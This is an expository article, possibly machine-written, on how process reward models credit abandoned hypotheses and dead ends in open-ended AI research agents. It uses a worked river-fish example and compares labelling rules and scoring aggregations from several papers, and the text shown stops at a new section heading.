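# Partial credit for abandoned hypotheses and dead ends in open-ended inquiry

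## What a dead end is and how steps of reasoning are rewarded

A dead end is a line of inquiry that an investigator pursues and later drops, and that does not enter the final conclusion. Research produces many dead ends, but few are published. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this gap with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a line rotates about one point in a set until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot. The solution takes a few sentences and needs no special knowledge, yet only a handful of the 600-odd contestants found one. According to the paper, most of the others tried convex hulls or tools from graph theory and got nowhere. The solution is easy to find online, but it is hard to find an explanation of why convex hulls fail.

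AI developers now build agents for open-ended research. These are language models that can run code, search the literature or order a measurement, and that choose what to do next. Such an agent can leave a written record of every step and observation in an attempt, in order and including the dead ends. This record is called a *trajectory*. A *step* is any part of a trajectory that a grader can score, such as a proposal, an inference, a test or a decision to stop. Whoever trains the agent has to decide how much to reward the abandoned parts. A step earns *partial credit* when its reward does not depend entirely on the final answer. Training may favour agents that try only what already looks certain if there is too little partial credit, or agents that explore aimlessly if there is too much.

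### An example: the missing fish

Suppose an agent asks why a river's fish count fell. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to pesticide runoff (A), 0.3 to a parasite (B), and 0.2 to a change in the counting method (C), which would mean the fish population did not fall. The agent assumes that exactly one of these is the cause, so the probabilities add up to 1. These are its *priors*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing a piece of evidence.

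The agent proposes A, that runoff caused the fall, and predicts from it that the riverbed will hold pesticide residues. It tests for residues and finds none, so it rejects A and turns to B.

The numbers are invented and describe no real river. The example also assumes a perfect test, one that finds residues if A is the cause and finds none if it isn't. No real assay is that good. Under this assumption, the clean result reduces A's probability to zero, and the 0.5 that A held passes to B and C in their old ratio, which leaves B at 0.6 and C at 0.4. These probabilities after the evidence are called *posteriors*. The example has no comparable test for B or C, so the agent may well finish with "probably a parasite" and nobody will be able to mark that right or wrong.

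### How rewards train and select

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters determine how probable each next token is. Developers first fit those parameters to a large amount of existing text. Rewards usually come later, through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a rule scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make text like the high-scoring attempts more probable. Over many problems, the model increasingly produces whatever the rule rewards, which may differ from what its designers intended.

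Rewards can also be used to choose among solutions without further training the model that writes them. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N solutions, a reward model (a second model trained to predict scores) ranks them, and only the top one is used. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) points out that, whether rewards are used for training or selection, the system is only as reliable as the reward model.

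An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. For a maths problem with a known answer, a program compares the model's answer with the key; for code, it runs the tests. These checks need few resources and scale well, but a single number for a long trajectory doesn't show where it went right or wrong. Suppose the river problem had an answer key. If the agent concluded B and B was right, the simplest training methods would reinforce every step it took, including its test of A. If the agent concluded B but the true cause was C, those methods would discourage every step, including the same test of A.

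Outcome rewards also give full credit to correct answers with gaps in their reasoning. Xiang and colleagues examined the mathematical example that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024. The solution reaches the correct answer but assumes, without proof, that one coefficient of a polynomial is zero. The model had checked this assumption in its longer private reasoning but left the check out of the solution. Xiang and colleagues estimate that the solution would score 5 points out of 7 in a competition, while a program that compares final answers gives it full marks.

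A *process reward model*, or PRM, scores each step of reasoning. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each line of model-written maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a PRM on the resulting dataset, PRM800K. They then used it to pick the best of 100 solutions to questions from recent maths and science exams. Its picks were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final results. The two models had different training sets, which may explain part of the gap, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data.

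Not everyone gets such results. Lightman and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, by Uesato and colleagues in 2022, in which the two kinds of supervision did about equally well on grade-school maths. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that step scores gave no useful training signal across three model sizes and two datasets, whether the scores came from language-model judges, rules that matched intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty. Where a plausible step reward existed, it was quite different for linear algebra and for logical inference.

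Another difficulty is that "process reward" doesn't name one quantity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a PRM as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct", and then writes down only the second of these, the probability that step *z* number *t* is correct given the problem *x* and the steps so far:

q(zₜ is correct | x, z₁, …, zₜ)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the step reward as the chance of finishing well from here, given the question *q* and the steps *s* up to number *k*:

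rₖ = P(correct final answer | q, s₁, …, sₖ)

An incorrect step may barely change the chance of a right answer, as when a model makes an arithmetic slip, notices it two lines later and finishes correctly. A faultless deduction inside a hopeless approach is a correct step, but a right answer remains unlikely.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) uses a third quantity, designed for agents that come up with research ideas. A language-model judge gives every action before the final write-up separate marks from 1 to 5 for exploration (how much new ground it covers compared with earlier actions) and contribution. The formula s′ = (s − 3)/2 converts each mark to a number between −1 and 1, so a 3 becomes 0. The two numbers count equally in the process score, which uses no answer key.

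### When nobody holds the answer

An *uncheckable inquiry* is an investigation with no answer key, proof checker or test that could grade its conclusion at the time of grading. A river authority may settle the fish question in five years, but the inquiry is still uncheckable if rewards must be assigned this week.

Such an inquiry has no outcome reward, and it also rules out a popular automatic way to label steps. That method starts from a half-finished solution, has a model complete it many times, and counts how many of the completions (*rollouts*) reach the right answer, so it needs a known right answer. Xiang and colleagues conclude that this rules out proofs and scientific derivations, and they excluded every question that asked for a proof when they assembled their own problems for reinforcement learning. They also derive a training objective that needs no verifier for the final solution,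 but it requires a stock of questions with written solutions, which the river example lacks. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a PRM without any step labels, but their method also starts from whether the final answer was correct.

Mathematics is no longer the best example of the problem. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ranks it among the easiest fields in which to check results, because a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs) either accepts a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. In the search for new materials, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability. An attempt to make the material can take months, and somebody must still interpret the result before it counts as evidence. This is a position paper, but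 its ordering is hard to dispute. The river belongs near the slow end.

The remaining option is for people or another model to judge the steps themselves. Lightman and colleagues expected easy-to-check final answers to become rarer in more complex domains, and they noted that without such an answer, grading a solution amounts to finding its first mistake. That works for a chain of deductions, but an inquiry that involves proposing, testing and discarding hypotheses may contain no mistake at all, unless the grader counts the first hypothesis that turned out to be false.

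### What "wrong step" runs together

At least seven different events can pass for a wrong step, and some of them are not wrong in any useful sense.

| What the agent does | At the river | The fault, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a false hypothesis | "Runoff may be the cause", when it isn't | None in the reasoning |
| Asserts it as fact | "Runoff is the cause", before any test | The claim outruns the evidence, and would do so even if it were true |
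| Infers validly from it | "If runoff is the cause, there will be residues" | None; the inference holds whether or not runoff is the cause |
| Runs a bad test | Samples sediment upstream of the farms | The result cannot count for or against A |
| Misreads a result | Takes a positive assay for a clean one | The test was sound and the reading was not |
| Drops a line unresolved | Leaves A while the samples are still at the laboratory | Depends on the reason, and on what the agent then reports |
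| Backtracks | Goes back to the list of causes and takes up B | None, if the reason for leaving A was good |

A *refuted hypothesis* is a conjecture that a competent test has counted against, which is different from an error in reasoning. Refuted hypotheses can even help an inquiry. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5.5 a registry that holds a probability for every hypothesis, which only validated evidence can change. One task was to determine which arrangement of atoms a fixed simulation model favours in a family of crystals, and why. The agent proposed a textbook-plausible electronic mechanism with a probability of 0.50, which tests lowered to 0.14. A refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Both were dead ends because neither entered the final rule, but Takahara and Mizoguchi credit the two refutations with redirecting the search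 towards an exception that did.

The agent assigns the probabilities in that registry itself, and they may be unreliable. Across the three tasks that Takahara and Mizoguchi report, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. They suggest that either the agent reserved high confidence for hypotheses that deserved it, or it never tested them hard enough.

Some published grading rules combine rows that the table separates. Jia and colleagues call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false *or* does not follow from what came before. This causes little trouble in mathematics, where they run their experiments, because a valid step from true premises has a true conclusion. In an empirical inquiry, however, the definition groups two very different faults. They also count every continuation of a trajectory as erroneous once the trajectory contains an error. A grader who took "runoff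 may be the cause" for a conclusion and applied both rules literally would mark the whole river trajectory as bad from its opening line, including the sound measurement and the correct rejection of A. Jia and colleagues don't propose this, but their definition makes the misuse easy. They set self-correction aside in their main analysis and say that their method extends to it after a conceptual transformation.

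*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) comes closer to it in practice. Its labelling prompt instructs a judge to look ahead in a maths solution and mark the current step incorrect if later reasoning corrected a flaw that began there. The list of flaws includes a "misleading direction". This rule is sensible for a slip in algebra, because the later correction is good evidence that the step was wrong. But "misleading direction" could also describe a reasonable conjecture that the model tested and gave up.

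There is some evidence that PRMs judge solutions less accurately when the solutions contain corrected mistakes. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of three PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the solutions in the other contained mistakes that the model writing them had later corrected. The best PRM judged 98% of the first set correctly and 88% of the second. Another went from 93% to 59%, and the weakest from 79% to 27%. The mistakes were mathematical errors rather than honest conjectures, so the figures suggest, but don't show, that the same PRMs would handle refuted hypotheses poorly. Yang and colleagues propose labelling a step as wrong if it builds on an error, and as right if it corrects the error or starts a fresh approach without errors. Under those rules, the agent's turn from A to B could earn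 full credit even if the grader had marked the proposal of A as a mistake.

*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason from evidence to the best explanation, uses "backtracking" to mean that the model explicitly identifies an error or flaw in its reasoning and changes direction. The agent at the river found residues missing from the mud, not a flaw in its reasoning. The method's separate measure of "differential elimination", the active refutation of alternative hypotheses, fits this case better. Training with the method's composite reward raised the score for elimination from 0.79 to 1.29 and for backtracking from 0.69 to 1.09, although neither was explicitly rewarded. In a broader sense that is more useful for inquiry, backtracking means leaving the current line and resuming from an earlier point, for whatever reason.

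The distinctions also change what looks wrong with current agents. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed agents across eight scientific domains and sorted their steps into hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates and commitments. In 53% of trajectories, the agent proposed hypotheses that it never set out to test. In 68% it gathered evidence that it did not use, and in only 26% did it revise a belief after a refutation. These results suggest that the agents' typical failing was that they seldom reached a proper refutation, not that they had too many refuted hypotheses. An outcome reward would not penalise any of these failures when the final answer happened to be right.

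Two cautions apply. None of the models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) was at the frontier by the autumn of 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the sorting, though it agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 trajectories.

### Four hard cases

Proof by contradiction is the hardest case for a rule that penalizes false steps. To show that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, a mathematician supposes that it is one, p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p is even. Writing p as 2k gives q² = 2k², so q is even too, which is impossible for a fraction in lowest terms. The proof is correct even though its opening supposition is false, the writer knows it is false, and everything up to the last line depends on it. A grader who marks steps down for false content would fail the proof at the first line unless they distinguished supposing a claim from asserting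 it.

The supposition isn't a dead end either, because the conclusion is simply that it is false. The rejection of A at the river is a little like this, since it is why B now stands at 0.6. If the final report names a parasite and never mentions runoff, A is a dead end by definition, even though it contributed something to the inquiry.

An agent can also run a sound test of a silly hypothesis. Suppose that, leaving aside the three stipulated causes, it proposes that the fish left because somebody painted a bridge green. It designs a good comparison between rivers with and without green bridges, collects the counts properly, reads them correctly and drops the idea. Its inferences are valid and its test is good, but it used its resources on a hypothesis that nobody had reason to believe. A grader who looks only for errors of logic will miss this fault in the choice of what to test.

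Lightman and colleagues met the same difficulty in maths solutions. Their labellers could call a step neutral if it was a poor suggestion but technically valid, which left whoever used the PRM to decide later whether neutral steps counted as good or bad. Under the scoring in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, the green bridge would presumably get a good exploration mark, because it is new ground, and a poor contribution mark that lowered its overall score.

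The most dangerous of the four is a true hypothesis that the agent rejects because of a unit error. In a version of the example where runoff really is the cause, the pesticide harms fish above 50 micrograms per kilogram of sediment, and the laboratory reports 0.08 milligrams per kilogram, which is 80 micrograms. The agent misreads the figure as 0.08 micrograms, decides that the river is practically clean, rejects A and turns to B. Anyone skimming the trajectory sees the same sequence of proposal, prediction, measurement, rejection and change of course as in the original, although the original agent reasoned well and this one rejected the right answer.

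An answer key would expose the difference, or at least show that something had gone wrong. When the answer can't be checked, only a grader who reads the laboratory report can find it. A registry like Takahara and Mizoguchi's helps, because it keeps every piece of evidence in a log that the agent can add to but not rewrite. It doesn't solve the problem, because the agent's own interpretation of the evidence still determines the verdict. If the misreading got past the validation check and pushed the probability of A down to 0.2 or below, the agent could mark A as refuted even though no competent test had counted against it.

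A line may also end because the budget ran out. Suppose the agent can afford ten sediment samples, loses seven in a flood, finds nothing in the other three and has no money for more. It has not refuted A, because three clean samples from a long river are weak evidence. If the agent writes "runoff ruled out", it is at fault for asserting something it doesn't know. If it writes "runoff unresolved, sampling incomplete", it has arguably done nothing wrong. Takahara and Mizoguchi's registry allows for this case. A hypothesis there can end as supported (at 0.8 or above), refuted (at 0.2 or below) or *dormant*, which means the agent has shelved it and given a reason.

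Reward designs differ in how they treat unfinished lines of inquiry. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), on training models for mathematics, penalises only the thoughts directly responsible for the error when a solution is wrong. It does not penalise thoughts that did not feed into the answer, to avoid suppressing ideas the model had not yet fully explored. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* instead penalises stopping early. It scores each allowed action that the agent did not use at −1, the same as the worst possible action, which gives the agent a reason to use its whole budget whether or not it has anything left to test. The environments used by Ríos-García and colleagues set a fixed limit on the number of iterations, so their count of untested hypotheses does not by itself distinguish those the agent neglected from those it had no time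 to test.

### Three standards

A grader might score a step of reasoning by one of three main standards. *Validity-based grading* scores a step by whether it is correct and justified given what came before. *Success-based grading* scores it by how much it changes the chance of a good final result. *Information-based grading* scores it by what it teaches about the question, whichever way the test comes out. The standards differ on how to credit an agent whose sound test refutes a reasonable hypothesis. The credit depends on the agent's grounds under the first standard, on whether the right answer came any nearer under the second, and on how much the agent learned under the third.

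## Grading steps by whether they are valid

Grading steps by whether they are valid suits inquiries whose answers cannot be checked, because the grader does not need to know the final answer. The argument for this method has two premises, that a competent grader can tell whether a step is justified from the question and the earlier steps alone, and that unjustified steps corrupt the conclusions that depend on them. If both are true, rewarding justified steps and penalising unjustified ones should make conclusions more reliable, including those that nobody can inspect directly.

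### Where a false hypothesis becomes a fault

In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the work behind PRM800K, Lightman (2023) described the grader's task as judging at each step whether the reasoning so far makes sense. His example was a solution to x² = 4 that reached the right answer despite wrong steps. The project's process reward model worked well without seeing any answers. It chose among many GPT-4 solutions to each of 500 held-out competition problems, and its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final results and 69.6% for a majority vote.

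However, Lightman and colleagues gave the final answers to the people who labelled the PRM's training data, because these could clear up a labeller's own misunderstandings. They withheld worked solutions so that labellers would not favour one route. They also accepted only labellers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test. An inquiry whose answer can't be checked gives a confused labeller no answer to consult, so the evidence that people can grade its steps is weaker than it appears from the PRM's results.

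The premise that a single error can corrupt everything after it fits a chain of deductions, where each line depends on the one before. An investigation, however, branches, so a mistake on a branch the agent abandons can affect the conclusion only if it influenced the decision to abandon that branch, as the misread laboratory figure did.

Neither premise makes "runoff may be the cause" a fault, because the agent had reason to propose it at the time and nothing in the final report depends on its being true. A grader could count it as a fault only by also assuming that a valid step must turn out to be true or lead toward the answer.

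Some labelling rules do make that assumption. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators labelled data for the baseline PRMs by comparing each model-written solution with a standard one and marking the first "significant error". This was a step whose reasoning was incorrect, or one that had to be revised before anyone could reach the correct solution. The agent at the river cannot conclude "parasite" without giving up "runoff", so an annotator who applied the rule literally would mark its opening hypothesis as a significant error and every later step as incorrect. The rule probably did little harm in *AutoPRM*, because the annotators saw school maths and commonsense questions, where a step that needs revising is usually a plain mistake.

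Even a perfect judge of validity would pass some bad inquiries, because it can grade only the steps that were taken. The untested hypotheses and unused evidence that Ríos-García and colleagues counted are omissions, and a trajectory can have many of them without containing an invalid inference.

Step scores may not help in training, even if they are based on validity. The process rewards tried in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* failed, which is a problem for grading steps by validity because validity ought to be easiest to judge in deduction. Some of those rewards matched intermediate values or measured a model's uncertainty, neither of which establishes whether an inference follows. But the language-model judges also failed, and an inquiry whose answers can't be checked would most likely have to use graders of that kind. Lightman and colleagues' results don't show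 whether step scores help in training, because they used their process reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### How OpenAI labelled PRM800K

The 2023 labelling rules for PRM800K were more tolerant of dead ends than some later ones. Lightman and colleagues define the three labels twice, and the definitions don't quite match. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading. In an appendix, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative.

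The difference matters for a sensible approach that will fail, such as using convex hulls in the windmill problem. This approach looks positive under the main text but is arguably only neutral under the appendix, because it gets the solver no closer to a solution.

OpenAI's instructions for the second phase of labelling allowed labellers to give the top mark to a step that a smart person might reasonably try, even if it proved to be the wrong direction, provided this was not immediately obvious. OpenAI wanted the model to learn how to recover from failed attempts. The lowest mark was for steps that made no sense for the problem, led into an immediately obvious dead end or went round in circles. Similarly, the labelling prompt in *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs beyond mathematics, allows a step to count as good "even if ultimately progress in the wrong direction", as long as the approach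 is logical.

These instructions already go beyond strict validity, because logic alone cannot determine whether an attempt was worth making. They also allow for diminishing returns. Suppose a solver looking for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ starts by computing 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. The early powers deserve the top mark because they help reveal a pattern in the last digits. If the solver keeps going, the labeller should eventually switch to the middle mark because the solution is stalling. OpenAI left the exact point to the labeller's judgement but suggested somewhere between the sixth and tenth powers.

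Another labelling instruction would transfer badly to research. OpenAI asked labellers to reject a step that they could not verify in about half a minute, with some allowance for rusty knowledge. *VersaPRM* likewise treats a step as bad if verifying it takes extensive effort. This penalises poor explanation in a maths exercise, but in the river case it would penalise the sediment test, which nobody can verify without checking the laboratory's records.

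The two phases of labelling also handled dead ends differently. In the first, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers marked several versions of each step. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive version, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. If every version was negative, the labeller could write a replacement. Solutions therefore never continued from a negative step. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelling stopped at the first negative step.

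Neither phase of PRM800K could show a model recovering from a step that a labeller had marked negative. If the labeller considered a dead end reasonable, labelling could continue through it and include the steps in which the model abandoned it. But the second phase drew mostly on convincing solutions with wrong answers, and only 13.2% of its solutions ended correctly, compared with 85.1% in the first. Most of the reasonable dead ends in PRM800K are therefore probably in solutions that later went wrong for some other reason.

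The first phase also revealed a weakness in rewarding steps for validity alone. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in endless sequences of neutral steps, which were reasonable and contained no errors but made frustratingly slow progress.

One example from Lightman and colleagues shows that a PRM trained on these labels can accept a failed attempt. The problem asks for a positive odd number *t*, smaller than 23, for which *t*(*t* + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 23. The model worked out that (*t* + 1)² must then leave a remainder of 2. It tried *t* + 1 = 3, which gives 9 and fails, and then 5, which gives 25 and works but makes *t* equal to 4, an even number. It then took the other square root, −5, and arrived at 17, the right answer. The PRM ranked this solution first out of 1,860, despite the refuted guess and the rejected candidate. They say they picked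 their examples by hand, so this one shows only that such a ranking can happen.

### After the first mistake

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake to keep labelling costs down and simplify the comparison with outcome supervision. Both outcome and process supervision would then show that a wrong solution contained an error, but only process supervision would show where. They left the later steps unlabelled, whereas the annotators for *AutoPRM*'s baselines marked them all as incorrect. Software can also restrict which labels annotators give. The annotation tool Potato has no neutral option in its first-error mode, according to its documentation, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*.

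The first negative mark matters a great deal in first-error labelling, and it is sometimes a close call. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as incorrect if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. They chose this threshold because the large PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels. Even so, an unusual conjecture that the PRM gave a 79% chance of being acceptable would be labelled negative, and the smaller models would learn nothing from the steps after it.

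Yang and colleagues set out to supply the missing labels. They attribute the PRMs' lower accuracy on self-corrected solutions to training data in which every step after an error is either missing or assumed to be wrong. Newer reasoning models often make a mistake, correct it and continue, a pattern that is rare or absent in the older data.

The two labelling rules are *error propagation*, for steps that build on an error, and *error cessation*, for steps that correct it or start afresh. OpenAI's o1 model applied the rules to produce 1.7 million training samples. In a manual check, people accepted 96.3% of o1's judgements and the reasons it gave for them, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The checkers read those reasons before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

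Yang and colleagues then tested several PRMs on the individual steps of 800 solutions. A PRM trained on PRM800K accepted 96% of the correct steps, but only 64% of the steps it accepted were correct. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted only 35% of the correct steps, but 94% of the steps it accepted were correct. The PRM trained under the new rules accepted 81% of the correct steps, and 85% of the steps it accepted were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.828, and the next best was 0.768.

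A PRM that rejects two-thirds of correct steps would be a poor guide for an agent that needs to recover from dead ends. However, these figures combine steps before an error with steps after it. The test labels also came partly from o1, which had labelled the new PRM's training data, so the new PRM may have had an advantage.

Yang and colleagues ran a more direct experiment, in which they kept the solutions the same and removed every label after the first error. The PRM trained on the full labels picked a correct solution from 64 candidates on 79.2% of 500 maths problems, compared with 78.0% for the one trained on truncated labels. When they gave the truncated version extra solutions, so that both had the same number of labels, it also scored 79.2%, and it did slightly better than the full version when choosing from 16 or 32 candidates. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, which has only 30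 problems, the PRM with full labels got seven right (23.3%), compared with six (20.0%) for truncated labels and five (16.7%) for truncated labels with extra solutions. The later labels seem to contain useful information, but the experiment is weak evidence that adding them is better than labelling more solutions.

The new PRM's lead over its rivals was larger on datasets whose solutions contained more words of reflection, such as "reconsider". On grade-school problems, solutions averaged 2.5 such words, and the PRM beat the average of its rivals by 0.4 percentage points. On AIME 2024, solutions averaged 12 such words, and the lead was 8 points. But the AIME problems are also harder, which might explain the trend just as well.

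In open-ended inquiry, these rules reward the recovery but still mark the abandoned line as incorrect. Suppose a judge calls the proposal of runoff an error. The prediction of residues and the sediment test build on that proposal, so they are marked incorrect too. The agent starts to earn credit only when it rejects runoff and turns to the parasite, although only the test gave it grounds to do so. If the judge instead accepts the proposal as a reasonable hypothesis, there is no error to propagate and every step can earn credit. Credit for the abandoned line therefore depends on how the judge labels the proposal, and Yang and colleagues give little guidance on that. Their annotator training listed "incorrect reasoning directions" among the errors, but the examples were misreading the problem and misapplying a formula, which are real mistakes.

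*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* counts a solution as a failure when labelling a step if the solution reached the right answer by revising that step. Its labelling prompt also covers steps that took a "misleading direction" and were corrected by later reasoning. This method improved agreement with the human labels in PRM800K, raising the F1 score from 0.521 to 0.685 for solutions by one 7-billion-parameter model. The combined score does not separate corrected slips from conjectures that the model reasonably gave up.

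The paper justifies the method by arguing that a step's correctness is intrinsic and should not depend on which model continues the solution. That is a good principle, and in mathematics a later correction is usually consistent with it. No new facts arrive during a proof, so if line nine revises line three, line three was already flawed. In the river case, the agent changed its mind because it learned of a laboratory result after making its original proposal, so the change is no evidence that the proposal was flawed.

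### What multiplication does to a detour

To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. If *p*ₜ is the PRM's probability that step *t* is correct given the steps before it, the score of a solution with *T* steps is

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The process reward model (PRM) scores a solution by its estimate of the probability that every step is correct. This makes sense for a proof, where one false step invalidates the result. It works less well for inquiry, because extra steps lower the score even when they are good, and one doubtful step lowers it however well the agent recovers.

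The table uses invented step scores to compare the product with three alternatives. Lightman and colleagues also tried the minimum, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* used the mean for its own PRMs, and Yang and colleagues used the last step's score.

| Trajectory | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
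| Twelve steps at 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Six steps at 0.95 and an earlier one at 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Suppose one agent goes straight to the parasite and reports it in six steps, while another spends six steps on runoff first and then takes the same six. If the PRM gives every step 0.95, the product of the step scores is 0.74 for the first agent and 0.54 for the second, which favours the agent that never tested the leading hypothesis. If the second agent's detour were a single step, and the PRM gave that step 0.3 because the hypothesis looked doubtful, the agent's score would fall to 0.22.

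A good PRM could reverse the first of these rankings. The agent that skipped runoff has less reason to conclude that a parasite is to blame, and a PRM that detected the gap might give that agent's final step 0.5. The agent's product would then be 0.95⁵ × 0.5, or about 0.39, which is lower than the more thorough agent's 0.54. The PRM would have to detect that a conclusion lacks support, which is harder than detecting an arithmetic error.

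Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product creates a slight bias against longer solutions. The bias hardly mattered in their tests. The product scored 78.2% and the minimum 77.6% when they counted neutral steps as positive, and 77.4% and 77.8% when they counted them as negative. But the solutions were all attempts at the same maths problems, and their lengths probably differed much less than those of a quick guess and a long investigation.

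Scoring only the last step removes the automatic penalty for length and any direct penalty for an early dead end, but it makes the whole score depend on one judgement. A process reward model (PRM) that treats every step after an error as incorrect will still give the last step a low score.

### Grading an inference on its assumptions

One possible repair is to grade each claim by whether it follows from the evidence so far together with the agent's current declared assumptions, rather than by whether it is true. Logicians already judge the steps that follow the opening supposition of a proof by contradiction this way.

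In the river example, the agent would declare "suppose runoff is the cause", and the grader would not check whether that line is true. The next line, "then the riverbed will hold residues", follows only if the pesticide settles in mud and lasts until the sampling date. A careful agent would declare those assumptions too, and the grader could mark down an agent that left them out. The grader would check "the samples were clean" against the laboratory report and would catch the unit error there. It could then accept "so runoff is not the cause" as valid given the remaining assumptions. If the agent later dropped one of them, the rejection of runoff would no longer hold.

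Real tests complicate this because they seldom rule anything out. Suppose the assay misses residues 20% of the time when runoff is the cause, and is always clean otherwise. A clean result then lowers the probability of runoff from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17

The step "runoff is ruled out" would be invalid, but "runoff now has about a one-in-six chance" would be valid. The grader still doesn't need to know what happened to the fish, but both the grader and the agent need a defensible figure for the assay's error rate.

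Existing PRMs partly grade steps this way. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a model to answer "true" or "false" to whether the current step is logically correct, given a goal, some initial information and the previous steps. The prompt does not mention progress towards the goal, so a sound inference can pass even if it belongs to a line of inquiry that will fail. But the prompt puts all the previous steps in one field, without distinguishing what the agent has established from what it has only supposed. A grader could take the supposition "runoff is the cause" as an established premise, or reject everything that follows from it because that claim is unproved.

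Conditional grading would protect sound reasoning about a false hypothesis, but it doesn't help decide which hypotheses are worth pursuing. "Suppose the green bridge drove the fish away" is as acceptable an assumption as any other, and everything the agent deduces from it may be valid.

### Scoring error and direction separately

Another repair is to score each step separately for errors and for direction. PathFinder-PRM, a model introduced in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), takes a similar approach. It first predicts whether a step is free of mathematical errors and whether it is consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. It then uses those two predictions in a second pass to estimate whether the step is both error-free and a good way towards the solution.

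Most of the training data came from PRM800K. Pala and colleagues converted each positive label to (1, 1, 1), the scores for sound mathematics, consistency and overall correctness. A neutral label, meaning that the step contains no error but is not the best move, became (1, 1, 0). For negative steps, they used another language model to identify which of the three had failed.

The labels (1, 1, 0) describe a sensible detour well. But PathFinder-PRM outputs only the probability of the third label as its reward, so an error-free detour still scores badly. Lightman and colleagues counted the same neutral labels as positive. As a result, a step that a human labeller marked neutral in 2023 can raise a solution's score under one PRM and lower it under another.

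The separation improved error detection. On ProcessBench, which asks a model to find the earliest error in a maths solution, PathFinder-PRM had an average F1 score of 69.5, compared with 67.6 for a version that learned only the final label. When the PRM chose each next step in a search from eight candidates, 48.3% of the solutions were right, compared with 45.5% for the version without the separation. A simple majority vote over eight complete solutions scored 48.0%, so the practical gain over voting was small. With PRM800K as the only training data, the ProcessBench advantage shrank to 0.3 points. The version without the separation was also better at spotting redundant and circular steps, scoring 62.1 against 58.9 on that part of PRMBench, another benchmark. None of these results separately measures how well the PRM grades reasonable approaches that a solver tried and gave up.

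A developer could use the same three outputs differently. For example, a step with an error might earn 0, an error-free detour 0.7 and error-free progress 1. The river agent would still earn credit for its work on runoff, but it would also have a reason to move on. Validity alone doesn't determine whether the middle figure should be 0.7 or 0.1, so the developer has to decide how much a sound but unsuccessful attempt is worth.

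*AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging the steps of agents that use software tools, labels a step +1 if it is correct and effective, 0 if it is "neutral or exploratory" and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. The 0 label covers reasonable exploratory reasoning and sensible tool calls that fail for outside reasons, such as a timeout. It also covers redundant restatements, so an agent that tries a promising idea may get the same mark as one that restates what it has already said. Repeating a failed action without a meaningful change of strategy gets −1.

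The sediment test might score above 0 under this scheme. A step earns +1 only if it is correct given the information available at the time and clearly brings the task closer to completion, for example by adding valid information that reduces the remaining uncertainty. A clean result showing that the leading hypothesis is false fits that description.

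## Grading steps by whether they lead to success

A grader can also score a step by how much it raises or lowers the chance of a good final result. By this standard, a dead end earns credit if pursuing it made the agent more likely to succeed. The calculation is easiest when the problem has a known answer, so most of the methods come from mathematics and question answering.

### The value of a state and of an action

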